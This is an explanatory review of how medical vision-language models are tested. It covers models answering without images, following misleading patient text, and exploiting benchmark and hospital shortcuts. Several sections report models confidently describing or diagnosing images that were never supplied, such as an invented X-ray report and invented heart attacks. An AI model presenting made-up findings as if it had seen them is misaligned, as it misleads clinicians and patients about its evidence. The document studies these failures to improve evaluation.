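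Benchmark developers often screen out questions that don't need their image by telling a model to guess when the image is missing. Questions that pass this screen may still be answerable when the tester omits the image without telling the model. The developers of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions in many subjects, removed questions that text-only models could solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 858 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions without images.

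### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Models can choose the right option without an image, and they may also describe the missing image as if they could see it. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them with no image attached. On average, the leading models gave a confident description more than 60% of the time. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

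Asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing the lungs as clear. Asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, it answered kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described the fibres. Gemini 3 Pro tended to invent serious diseases. When the test was repeated 200 times for each of five types of medical image, its most common diagnoses included heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma. The prompt in that experiment falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes the mistake more understandable, but a hospital's software could easily send the same statement after a failed upload.

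A plausible description of an image is poor evidence that a model used it. Gu and colleagues read models' explanations and found correct answers supported by features that weren't in the image. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 NEJM and VQA-RAD questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models answer without the image through two processes. A model may answer from patterns in the text without representing any image, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. To look for traces of these processes, the team examined the internal activity of open models that had been given the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same one without the image, then trained simple classifiers to recognise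 such answers from the activity alone.

A linear classifier using Qwen3-VL-32B's activity identified mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96% when the classifier could compare the activity for two rewordings of one question, only one of which had produced a mirage-like answer. On MedXpertQA, where the question text reveals more about the answer, the figures were 57% and 76%. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two processes as a hypothesis, and a label based on similar answers can't prove that the model ignored the image. If the hypothesis is right, removing cues from the questions would stop only the answers that come from the text.

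### Where the extra points come from

The simplest way to answer without the image is to always give the most common answer, which works when some answers are more frequent than others. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain MRI questions, tested two methods on each of several public benchmarks, running Gemini 2.5 Pro on the text alone and giving the most common answer for each type of question. The better result was 49.2% on MedBookVQA and 52.0% on M3D-VQA, where guessing gives 25%.

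*NeuroQA*'s developers removed question types with one dominant answer, balanced yes and no answers, spread the correct options evenly across the letters and deleted dataset names from the questions. Without the image, models beat chance by less on *NeuroQA* than on any other benchmark the developers compared, so much of the problem is avoidable.

Not every model can exploit these cues. When *LiteMedCoT-VL* tested small models without the images, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 36.5%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. InternVL2-2B and SmolVLM2-2.2B both fell to 21.9%, apparently because they kept choosing the same letter.

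Wording can reveal more about the correct answer than answer frequencies do. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that models beat chance on Polish medical exams when given only the answer options. Most models also did better with the question but no image than with the image but no question. That comparison is less of a problem than it sounds, because a person would also struggle without the question.

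A text-only model beat every image-reading model on ReXVQA, whose questions GPT-4o wrote. Asadi and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B on 100,000 of the public training questions without their X-rays. On the private test set, it also beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions before fine-tuning.

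The text-only model had an advantage over the radiologists because only it had trained on 100,000 questions written by GPT-4o, which also wrote the test questions. It presumably learned patterns in those questions, such as which findings tend to appear as wrong options. These patterns wouldn't help with a real patient, for whom nobody has yet written a report or a set of options. But any VLM fine-tuned on ReXVQA can learn them too, which would raise its score without improving its reading of X-rays.

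Memorization is harder to rule out when a benchmark is online. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. The name contains no medical information, so the model had probably learned something about the benchmark during training.

The patient's history can also give away the diagnosis, which is acceptable in a clinical test. Suppose a vignette describes a 68-year-old with fever, a cough and crackles at the base of the right lung, and the model must give the most likely diagnosis. A good doctor would suspect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray, because the history raises its pre-test probability. A test of clinical reasoning should give credit for that. Removing the history to force the model to use the image would make the question less like a doctor's work.

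The same question is a bad test of vision, because a model could get it right without being able to tell an X-ray of pneumonia from a normal one. A developer who reported the result as skill in radiology would be wrong. Testers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. GPT-5's 82.9% on the text of JAMA cases may reflect a good deal of medical knowledge, some of it useful to doctors, but it is not a reason to trust GPT-5 to read a scan. An imbalance between yes and no answers, by contrast, is a fault in both kinds of test, because the share of "no" answers in a benchmark has no bearing on a patient's illness.

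### Filtering the questions with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that need the image. It works on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark, silently leaving out the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and also remove whatever it answers correctly.
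4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They applied it to three benchmarks, without the optional third step.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
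| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

GPT-5.1's real ability on MicroVQA is not necessarily 15.4%, because B-Clean removes good questions along with bad ones. If three models guessed independently, without images, on a flawless benchmark with five options per question, the chance that all three would miss a given question would be 0.8³, or 51%. B-Clean would therefore discard 49% of the questions, even though every one of them needs its image.

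The selection also lowers scores on the remaining questions. Easy questions are more likely to be removed, because a model can often work out the answer from general knowledge. Since every model failed every remaining question without the image, a model that repeated its text-only answers would score 0%, rather than the roughly 20% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below chance, which suggests that the text of many remaining questions makes a wrong answer look likely.

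The published counts show roughly how large this effect is. GPT-5.1 answered 456 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 641 with them. Even if it got those 456 right again with images, it must also have correctly answered at least 185 of the 586 it had missed without them. That is 32%, at least twice its B-Clean score. The rest of the drop comes from removing questions that one of the Gemini models had answered without the image.

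Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Two of the three rankings changed after cleaning, but in both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places and finished at most 2 points apart. The more informative result is on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 lost its 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Showing the model a different image

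Testing a model without the image measures how well it can answer from the text alone. Testers can check whether its answer depends on the image by changing the image and keeping the text the same.

Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM cases and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

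Gu and colleagues interpret the drops in score as a sign that models have learned to associate particular images with particular answers. But GPT-5 still chose the right answer for the new image 51.7% of the time. A model that ignored the images would have scored far lower, because it would have kept giving the old answers, nearly all of which were now wrong. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the new images were harder, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. With only 40 cases, the result is best taken as evidence that GPT-5 uses images unreliably.

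Training can make a model rely less on the image. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, whether the model used the image or a shortcut. After the model was trained on medical questions with images, its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of its answers that changed when the testers altered the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

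A follow-up by Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tried to correct this with a different reward. Their model, CORAL, starts from the same Qwen model. During training, it saw each question twice, once with the right image and once with a very similar image that had a different answer in its own dataset entry. The reward was

r = 1[correct] + 0.5 × 1[answer differs between the two images]

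where each bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. A model that answers from the text alone gives the same answer both times and misses the extra half point. The table shows the results on 400 questions, 100 each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

| Model | Correct image | Blank image | No image | Same answer after scrambling the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
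| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

CORAL was the most accurate, and its gain over the original Qwen is probably not due to chance. The share of cases it got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. But its accuracy rose by about as much with a blank image as with the real one, so much of the gain doesn't seem to come from better use of the image. It gave the same answer to a scrambled image as to the real one 70% of the time, more often than any other model in the table, which Zafar and colleagues report as an unfavourable result.

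The choice of paired images may be a problem, because the "different answer" belongs to the question that originally came with the second image. Two similar chest X-rays might have the answers "yes" and "no" because one question asked about the heart and the other about a fracture. The right answer to the first image's question could then be the same for both images, but training would still reward the model for changing its answer.

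The two reports are not independent evidence, because both come from work led by Anas Zafar and they give the same scores for the three Qwen versions. One describes the altered images as pictures from other questions, the other as scrambled pictures. The blog post's most striking claim is that the text-trained model scored higher on PathVQA with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). If those scores come from the same 100 PathVQA questions, the nine-point difference could be chance.

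Other groups are building such changes into the test itself. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, and counted how many of a model's correct answers stayed the same. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that compares how strongly a model favours its answer with the real image and with the image blacked out, blurred or removed. An answer that is just as likely without the real image is classed as risky, even if the model is confident in it.

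*MedVIGIL* (2026) tests whether a model can detect that a question is no longer answerable. Four radiologists supervised its 300 cases, in which the question may contain a false premise or the relevant part of the image may be corrupted. In those situations, a fluent answer counts as a failure. For the 68-year-old, such a test might mask the lower right lung and ask about the opacity, and the model should respond that the area isn't visible.

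Models that are given a way to decline may not use it sensibly. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave models an "I don't know" option on VQA-RAD's yes/no questions. With clear images, MedGemma chose it for 0.1% of questions and Ovis, a general model, for 98.6%. They then took questions that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, and blurred the images or added noise in steps. They noted the point at which its confident, correct answers were no more common than the most frequent answer in the sample. At that point, MedGemma still committed to an answer in 16% to 100% of cases across three datasets and the two kinds of damage.

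### Do newer models still do this?

Most of these models are from 2025, so their failures might not apply to later models, which have had mixed results. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* tested models on questions about 3D cancer scans, then repeated the questions with blank images. Without the scans, GPT-5.2 scored 12 to 16 points lower on liver MRI, and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 29 points lower on one set of liver CT questions, so both evidently used those scans. On lung CT, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher with blank images.

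Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest scores, but its score on liver scans hardly changed without the images. On one set of lung questions, it scored 73% without the images and 56% with them. It is newer than any model that Gu and colleagues or Asadi and colleagues tested for accuracy without images, and its results are one of the clearest cases of a high score that doesn't depend on the image. None of these experiments covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, but their low scores on naming what an image shows suggest that vision was still a weak point in 2026.

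Whether a question can be answered without the image can depend as much on the benchmark as on the model. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced its test images with blank ones, accuracy fell by roughly 25% for all five models. In the models' written reasoning, scores for visual observations fell more sharply than scores for medical knowledge, as expected if the questions depend on the images.

Using a better model doesn't fix questions that can be answered from their text, and a better model may well answer more of them without the image. On NEJM cases without images, GPT-5 got 67.6%, while DeepSeek-VL2, a weaker model, got 25.3%. If a new model scores higher than GPT-5 on NEJM, the improvement could come from better image interpretation or better medical knowledge, and only a second run without the images would help show which.

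## What happens when models are given the patient's history?

Models, like radiologists, usually diagnose more accurately when they have the patient's history as well as the image. A higher score alone doesn't show whether a model combined the history with the image or guessed the diagnosis from the history and barely used the image. To find out, researchers have added text to images, swapped text between patients and written deliberately misleading text. Models often follow the text even when it contradicts the image, especially when the text states what the image is supposed to show.

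### Adding a few facts about the patient

In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues tested seven models on 60 X-rays, 60 CT slices and 60 MRI slices from a university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Two radiologists had picked the images because each clearly showed the disease. Each model received every image twice, first with a prompt that asked only for the most likely diagnosis, then with one that added the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

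Overall accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%. Two radiologists also checked the answers for findings that weren't in the image, and the share with at least one fell from 81.4% to 67.4%.

| Model (accessed December 2024 to March 2025) | Correct, image only | Correct, with history | Invented finding, image only | Invented finding, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 22% | 36% | 60% | 43% |
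| GPT-4o | 13% | 33% | 84% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12% | 27% | 84% | 73% |
| Google Vision AI | 9% | 23% | 87% | 72% |
| Perplexity AI | 10% | 19% | 87% | 79% |
| LLaVA-Med | 2% | 19% | 82% | 65% |
| LLaVA | 6% | 11% | 86% | 79% |

LLaVA-Med went from 4 correct diagnoses to 34. Only LLaVA's gain in accuracy was small enough to be chance.

The models may have invented fewer findings because the history helped them interpret the image, or because it helped them guess the disease. A model that guesses the right disease from the complaint will probably describe its typical features, which are likely to be in the image. The Aachen team didn't run the models on the history alone, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The second prompt also named the type of image and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis, and these changes may have contributed to the drop in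 invented findings.

An invented finding can be hard to notice. When given the patient's history, Gemini 2.0 described findings that fit its diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases, but 78 of its answers included a finding that wasn't in the image. So at least 70 answers were plausible but partly invented.

In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started instead with the history and added images. They used 720 radiology cases, half from an online teaching collection and half from routine work at a Chinese hospital. Radiologists scored each model's list of five diagnoses from 0 to 3, giving less credit when the correct diagnosis was lower on the list. Adding radiologist-selected images raised the average score of each of the ten models, by 20% to 139%.

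Models given a history therefore do get some useful information from the image, though every average stayed below 1.5. They also depended on the radiologist's selection of images, since all eight models that could process whole scans at the full frame rate scored lower with the whole scan than with the selected images.

History seems to help less when a radiologist has already interpreted the image. In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o the written findings for 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease. They then added the patient's complaint or history, followed by the laboratory results. Neither addition produced a statistically significant gain. Accuracy on liver disease rose from 64–68% to 72–76%, which could be a real benefit that 101 patients were too few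 to confirm. The radiologists had presumably seen the request forms, so the history may already have influenced their written findings.

These results suggest that the history helped so much in Aachen partly because the models were poor at reading the images.

### Right answers that the history turned wrong

Adding text to an image can raise a model's overall accuracy even if it worsens its answers in some cases. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, by Sheng, Shen and colleagues, tested three models on 272 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first with the image alone and then with the text as well.

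| Model | Image only | Image and text | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 47.1% | 89.0% | 120 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 88.6% | 89 | 8 |
| Doubao | 42.6% | 71.0% | 77 | 0 |

In one case, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o both switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one when text about the patient was added. The images were a brain MRI with several ring-shaped lesions and a microscope picture of branching, thread-like bacteria, and from these both models chose nocardiosis, a rare bacterial infection. The text described an elderly patient with a weakened immune system and mentioned Gram-positive rods, a broad class of bacteria. Both models then chose listeriosis. Listeria is also a Gram-positive rod and often infects such patients, so it was reasonable to suspect it from the text. But Listeria doesn't form branching threads, so the microscope picture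 should have ruled it out.

In another case, a chest X-ray had the "sandstorm" look of pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a disease in which tiny calcium deposits fill the air sacs. One model diagnosed the disease correctly at first, but changed its answer to bleeding in the lungs after reading about the patient's cough and breathlessness.

Sheng and colleagues ran each case only once per condition, so some of the changes from right to wrong answers may be random variation. These changes were also rare: Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o lost 14 right answers and corrected 209 wrong ones. This is to be expected with published cases, because their editors choose text that fits the diagnosis. Hospital records, by contrast, can be out of date, incomplete or filed under the wrong patient.

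### Giving a model another patient's text

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the text and the image conflict. The test used 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, 500 normal and 500 with exactly one of five abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. Eight models classified each case as normal or abnormal, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

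The team then created conflicts between the X-ray and the text by replacing one or the other with that of a patient from the opposite group.

| Model | Matching text and X-ray | Text from the opposite group | X-ray from the opposite group | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
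| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Restrepo and colleagues scored GPT-5's answers with the wrong X-ray against the original label, which still matched the text but no longer matched the X-ray. Its score of 0.82 therefore means that about 82% of its answers matched the text and were wrong for the X-ray shown. Since there were only two possible answers, the other 18% or so matched the new X-ray. When the team replaced the text instead, GPT-5's answers also matched the text in about 82% of cases.

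GPT-5 had some ability to read the X-rays, with an accuracy of 0.67 on the images alone. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.50 on the same test, no better than guessing. MedGemma did better with the text alone than with the text and the X-ray together.

The team also measured the negative flip rate, the share of a model's right answers that become wrong after a change to the input:

NFR = (cases right before the change and wrong after it) / (cases right before the change)

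The negative flip rate, the share of initially right answers that become wrong, shows harm that accuracy can hide. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and a change to the text turns 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 0.80, but the negative flip rate is 100/800, or 12.5%.

When the text came from the opposite group, the published flip rates ranged from 0.313 for Janus-Pro, a general model, to 0.660 for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 at 0.619. When the X-ray came from the opposite group, they ranged from 0.020 to 0.155. The rates for the text seem too low. GPT-5's correct answers fell from about 830 to about 180, so at least 650 of the 830 must have flipped, a rate of 0.78. The published rates may use a different denominator or a different set of runs. The accuracies are safer to rely on, and they imply an even larger effect of swapping the text.

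### Was the text a history or a report?

How bad this behaviour is depends on what the text contained, and the paper describes the text in two ways. When it describes the dataset, it says each X-ray is paired with a radiologist's report of the findings. In its formal definition, it calls the same text the "clinical indication/history", meaning the reason for the test and the patient's background. Its example of a mismatch, a normal X-ray with a history describing "Pleural Effusion", fits either description, so the methods don't establish which kind of text the models received.

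If it was the report, siding with it was partly reasonable. GPT-5 was right only 67% of the time from the X-ray alone. Suppose that a report is right 95% of the time (an invented figure) and that its errors are independent of GPT-5's. When the two disagree, the probability that the report is right is

(0.95 × 0.33) / (0.95 × 0.33 + 0.05 × 0.67) = 0.90

A model that reads images as poorly as GPT-5 should usually defer to such a report. Its mistake would then be failing to notice that the report belonged to another patient, and it couldn't raise that doubt in a yes/no answer. The test would also be partly circular, because the labels in MIMIC-CXR come from the reports.

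The failure is much more serious if the text was only a history. "Shortness of breath" makes an abnormal X-ray more likely but doesn't show what is on a particular patient's X-ray. A model whose answers matched such text 82% of the time would be describing the X-ray based on the patient's symptoms.

GPT-5's text-only accuracy of 0.83 is high for a line or two about symptoms, which suggests that many of the texts stated findings. It doesn't prove this, because a request form can also name a known disease. Either way, GPT-5 scored the same 0.83 when given the matching text and X-ray together, so that score is no evidence that it used the X-ray.

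### Old reports that don't matter

Hospital software may also give a model far more of the patient's record than it needs. To simulate this, Restrepo and colleagues had GPT-5 generate up to five earlier reports for each patient, on a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray. The earlier reports were all normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal.

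| Model | No old reports | Five old reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

GPT-5 lost only two points, while MedGemma 1.5 lost fourteen. Its training on health records evidently didn't teach it to disregard a normal knee.

A radiologist would want to see the report on the earlier chest X-ray, so the paper isn't quite right to call all five reports irrelevant. Still, that earlier report shouldn't override what the current X-ray shows. GPT-5 could have done well without starting to rely on the image, because the prompt still included the current text, and it could follow that text and ignore the older reports.

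### True and false versions of the same context

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, tested different kinds of context separately, which helps with the question that Restrepo and colleagues left open. For each of 240 chest X-rays, a radiologist confirmed one finding and chose a second that was plausible but wrong. The team then prepared a true and a false version of up to five kinds of context:

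- the indication, meaning the reason for the test
- the report on an earlier X-ray
- a preliminary note about the current X-ray
- an earlier X-ray, which in the false version came from another patient
- an arrow on the current X-ray, pointing to the finding or away from it

In the false texts, the radiologist changed the finding but kept details such as the side of the body and the severity. Because the X-ray stays the same, any change in a model's answer must come from the context.

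Models chose among 12 labels, first from the X-ray alone and then with false context added. The switch-to-wrong rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong with the context, which makes it a negative flip rate with the image-only answers as the baseline. Lee and colleagues also counted how many of these switches were to the finding that the false context suggested. Errors unrelated to that suggestion would be spread over all the wrong labels.

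The table gives averages for ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the team queried in May 2026.

| Context | Switched to wrong, true version | Switched to wrong, false version | Share of false-version switches that landed on the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
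| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The true versions serve as a control. Even a true indication turned nearly a third of right answers wrong, so only about 14 of the 45.6 points are due to the indication being false. For the preliminary note, the difference between the false and true versions is 65 points. Models evidently follow text most when it states what the current X-ray shows. GPT-5's steep drop in the earlier experiment looks more like the result for the note than the result for the indication, which is another hint that the text it was given contained findings.

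The false earlier X-ray hurt performance only slightly more than the true one. The models may have got little information from either one, since many of them are poor at comparing two X-rays.

For two of the newest models, a true indication raised scores more than a false one lowered them. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4% from the X-ray alone, 37.1% with a true indication and 27.9% with a false one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 21.2%, 31.7% and 20.4% under the same conditions. The false preliminary note lowered scores much more than the false indication did, to 10.8% for GPT-5.5 and 11.7% for Claude Opus 4.7.

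The study's main weakness is that the models were bad at the task to begin with. Their accuracy from the X-ray alone ranged from 8.3%, the level of guessing, to 35.8%. Some of their right answers must have been lucky guesses, which can change with any edit to the prompt. This probably explains part of why the models switched answers when given true context.

The labels also overlap. "Lung opacity", "consolidation" and "pneumonia" are separate options, although pneumonia often appears as consolidation, which is a kind of opacity. If the reference answer for the 68-year-old's X-ray is "lung opacity" and a model changes its answer to "pneumonia" after reading about fever and a cough, the benchmark would count that as a switch to a wrong answer, though a doctor might well do the same. A second radiologist who checked 51 of the cases confirmed the reference finding in 43.

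Better instructions can reduce the effect of false context. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed with it, the rate at which it switched answers after a false preliminary note fell from 76.7% to 41.1%. Telling it only that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference. Restrepo and colleagues likewise found that an instruction to prioritise the image had little effect. Lee and colleagues didn't test the successful instruction with true context, so it may also have made GPT-5.5 less likely to use correct information.

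Human readers don't always benefit from context either. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of people's written reasoning about chest X-rays, readers who referred to the clinical context did better than those who didn't on 29.4% of images and worse on 26.7%.

### History that shows in the image

Some of a patient's history is visible in the image, so leaving out the text doesn't remove all of it. For example, a patient with a collapsed lung may already have a chest drain, and a model can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse.

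In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026) studied how much the patient's history affects scores on MIMIC-CXR. They tested image classifiers, which are simpler than VLMs and take no text. To estimate each patient's pre-test probability, they used a language model to convert the discharge summaries from all earlier hospital stays into vectors, then trained a second model to predict from these vectors what the next X-ray would show.

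The old summaries alone predicted the labels moderately well, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.57 to 0.77. The team then paired each X-ray that showed a given finding with one that didn't, choosing patients with nearly the same pre-test probability. Within these pairs, the history no longer helps tell the two X-rays apart.

The image classifier did worse on the matched pairs for all 13 labels. Its area under the curve fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and from 0.92 to 0.85 for fluid around the lung.

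The classifier may have been relying on visible signs of the history, such as the drain. But matching also makes the task harder, because it keeps the patients who have the disease and drops most of the low-risk patients who don't. The remaining patients without the disease often have a history that made it likely, and their X-rays may look abnormal for other reasons.

A second method kept every patient but gave each case a weight:

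w = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | C = c)

Here Y is the label and C is the pre-test probability. Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease, and one patient has it although the probability estimated from the old notes was only 2%. That case gets a weight of 0.10/0.02, or 5, so surprising cases count for more. Scores again fell for all 13 labels, but by less, and only six of the falls were statistically significant. The larger drop in the matched pairs is therefore probably due in part to the remaining patients being harder cases.

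Wang and colleagues also found that the classifier performed worse when doctors already suspected disease. For fluid in the lungs (edema), its area under the curve was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest pre-test probability and 0.812 in the quarter with the highest. A model's average benchmark score can therefore overstate how much it would help with the patients doctors worry about most. Nobody has shown that VLMs follow the same pattern, but a VLM benchmark could check for it.

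### Telling good use of the history from bad

A benchmark that includes the patient's history has to distinguish between models that use the history as evidence, models that are misled by it and models that ignore it. The right behaviour depends on the question. For example, the answer to "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" is the same whatever the history, so a model has been misled if a false note changes its answer from "yes" to "no". The false versions in *MC-CXR* test for this directly, and the lost *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are probably examples of it. The exchanged texts are also evidence of this if they were histories, but weaker evidence if they were reports.

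The answer to "Does this patient have pneumonia?", however, should depend on the history. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the same opacity meant a 30% chance of pneumonia in one patient and 89% in another. A model that gave both patients the same probability would be ignoring the history. LLaVA's gain in Aachen may have been small because it ignored the complaint, or because it used the complaint but still failed to work out the diagnosis. Ignoring text can also be correct, as when GPT-5 disregarded old reports on knees and wrists.

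A model that uses the history as evidence should respond to both the history and the image. The gains in the Aachen study show that models respond to the history, and the gains Wu and colleagues measured show that they also respond to selected images. Neither study varied the history and the image independently. In *MC-CXR*, all ten models did much better with a true preliminary note, so none ignored text altogether, but they could have copied the answer from the note.

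All of these tests have one reference answer for each image. None of them pairs the same X-ray with two realistic histories that call for different answers, so they are much better at detecting when a history has misled a model than when the model has used it well.

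## What if the right answer depends on the hospital?

Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and their pathology laboratories stain tissue differently. They also differ in which drug they give for a finding, whom they call about it and when they repeat the scan. A good model should read an X-ray the same way whichever machine took it but adapt its treatment advice to the hospital's rules, and models have had trouble with both.

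### Different scanners and stains

*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three medical VLMs on chest X-rays from three datasets: MIMIC-CXR (intensive-care patients at a US hospital), OpenI (US outpatients) and PadChest (a regional hospital in Spain). For each X-ray, the models had to state whether each of six findings was present.

CheXagent, a model that specialises in chest X-rays, missed between 8% and 44% of cases for each finding in MIMIC-CXR. On the Spanish X-rays, it missed 89% of enlarged hearts and every case of the other five findings. MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 judgements on the Spanish X-rays. Accuracy alone would have hidden these failures, because each of the six findings was present in at most 9.3% of those X-rays.

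The scanners are only one possible cause. The Spanish collection had far less disease, some findings had as few as six cases, and each collection's labels came from a different automated method. The question format also mattered. LLaVA-Med reported no findings on any X-ray when the researchers asked for a statement on each finding, but every finding on every X-ray when they asked separate yes/no questions.

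CheXagent could still extract some useful information from the Spanish X-rays. When Yu and colleagues measured how strongly it favoured "yes", its area under the ROC curve was 0.69, clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of its failure may therefore come from a threshold for answering "yes" that was too high for that hospital.

A model can also learn to recognise where an image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal features of chest X-ray models to identify the scanner's manufacturer and the institution. It was 85.7% accurate across 15 manufacturers, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one, and 46.6% accurate across 37 institutions, compared with 20.3%.

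A model can use the hospital as a shortcut if some hospitals see more disease than others. Suppose that half of the training X-rays come from hospital A, where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 10% do. A model that answers "pneumonia" for everyone at A and "no pneumonia" for everyone at B is right 85% of the time without examining the lungs, but this rule doesn't help at a new hospital. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cites an earlier pneumonia detector that could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from and did worse on X-rays from outside.

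Pathology slides also carry traces of the hospital they came from, partly because each laboratory stains tissue in its own way. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models that turn images into features, as the vision encoder in a VLM does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, for all but one of them, the medical centre could be predicted from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy ones.

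That case comes from work by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, who also developed a robustness index. For each small piece of a slide, they find the pieces that the model treats as most similar. They then calculate

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts similar pieces that show the same type of tissue but come from another hospital, and OS counts those that show a different type of tissue but come from the same hospital. A model that grouped images by tissue and ignored the hospital would score 1. The 20 models in the study scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*.

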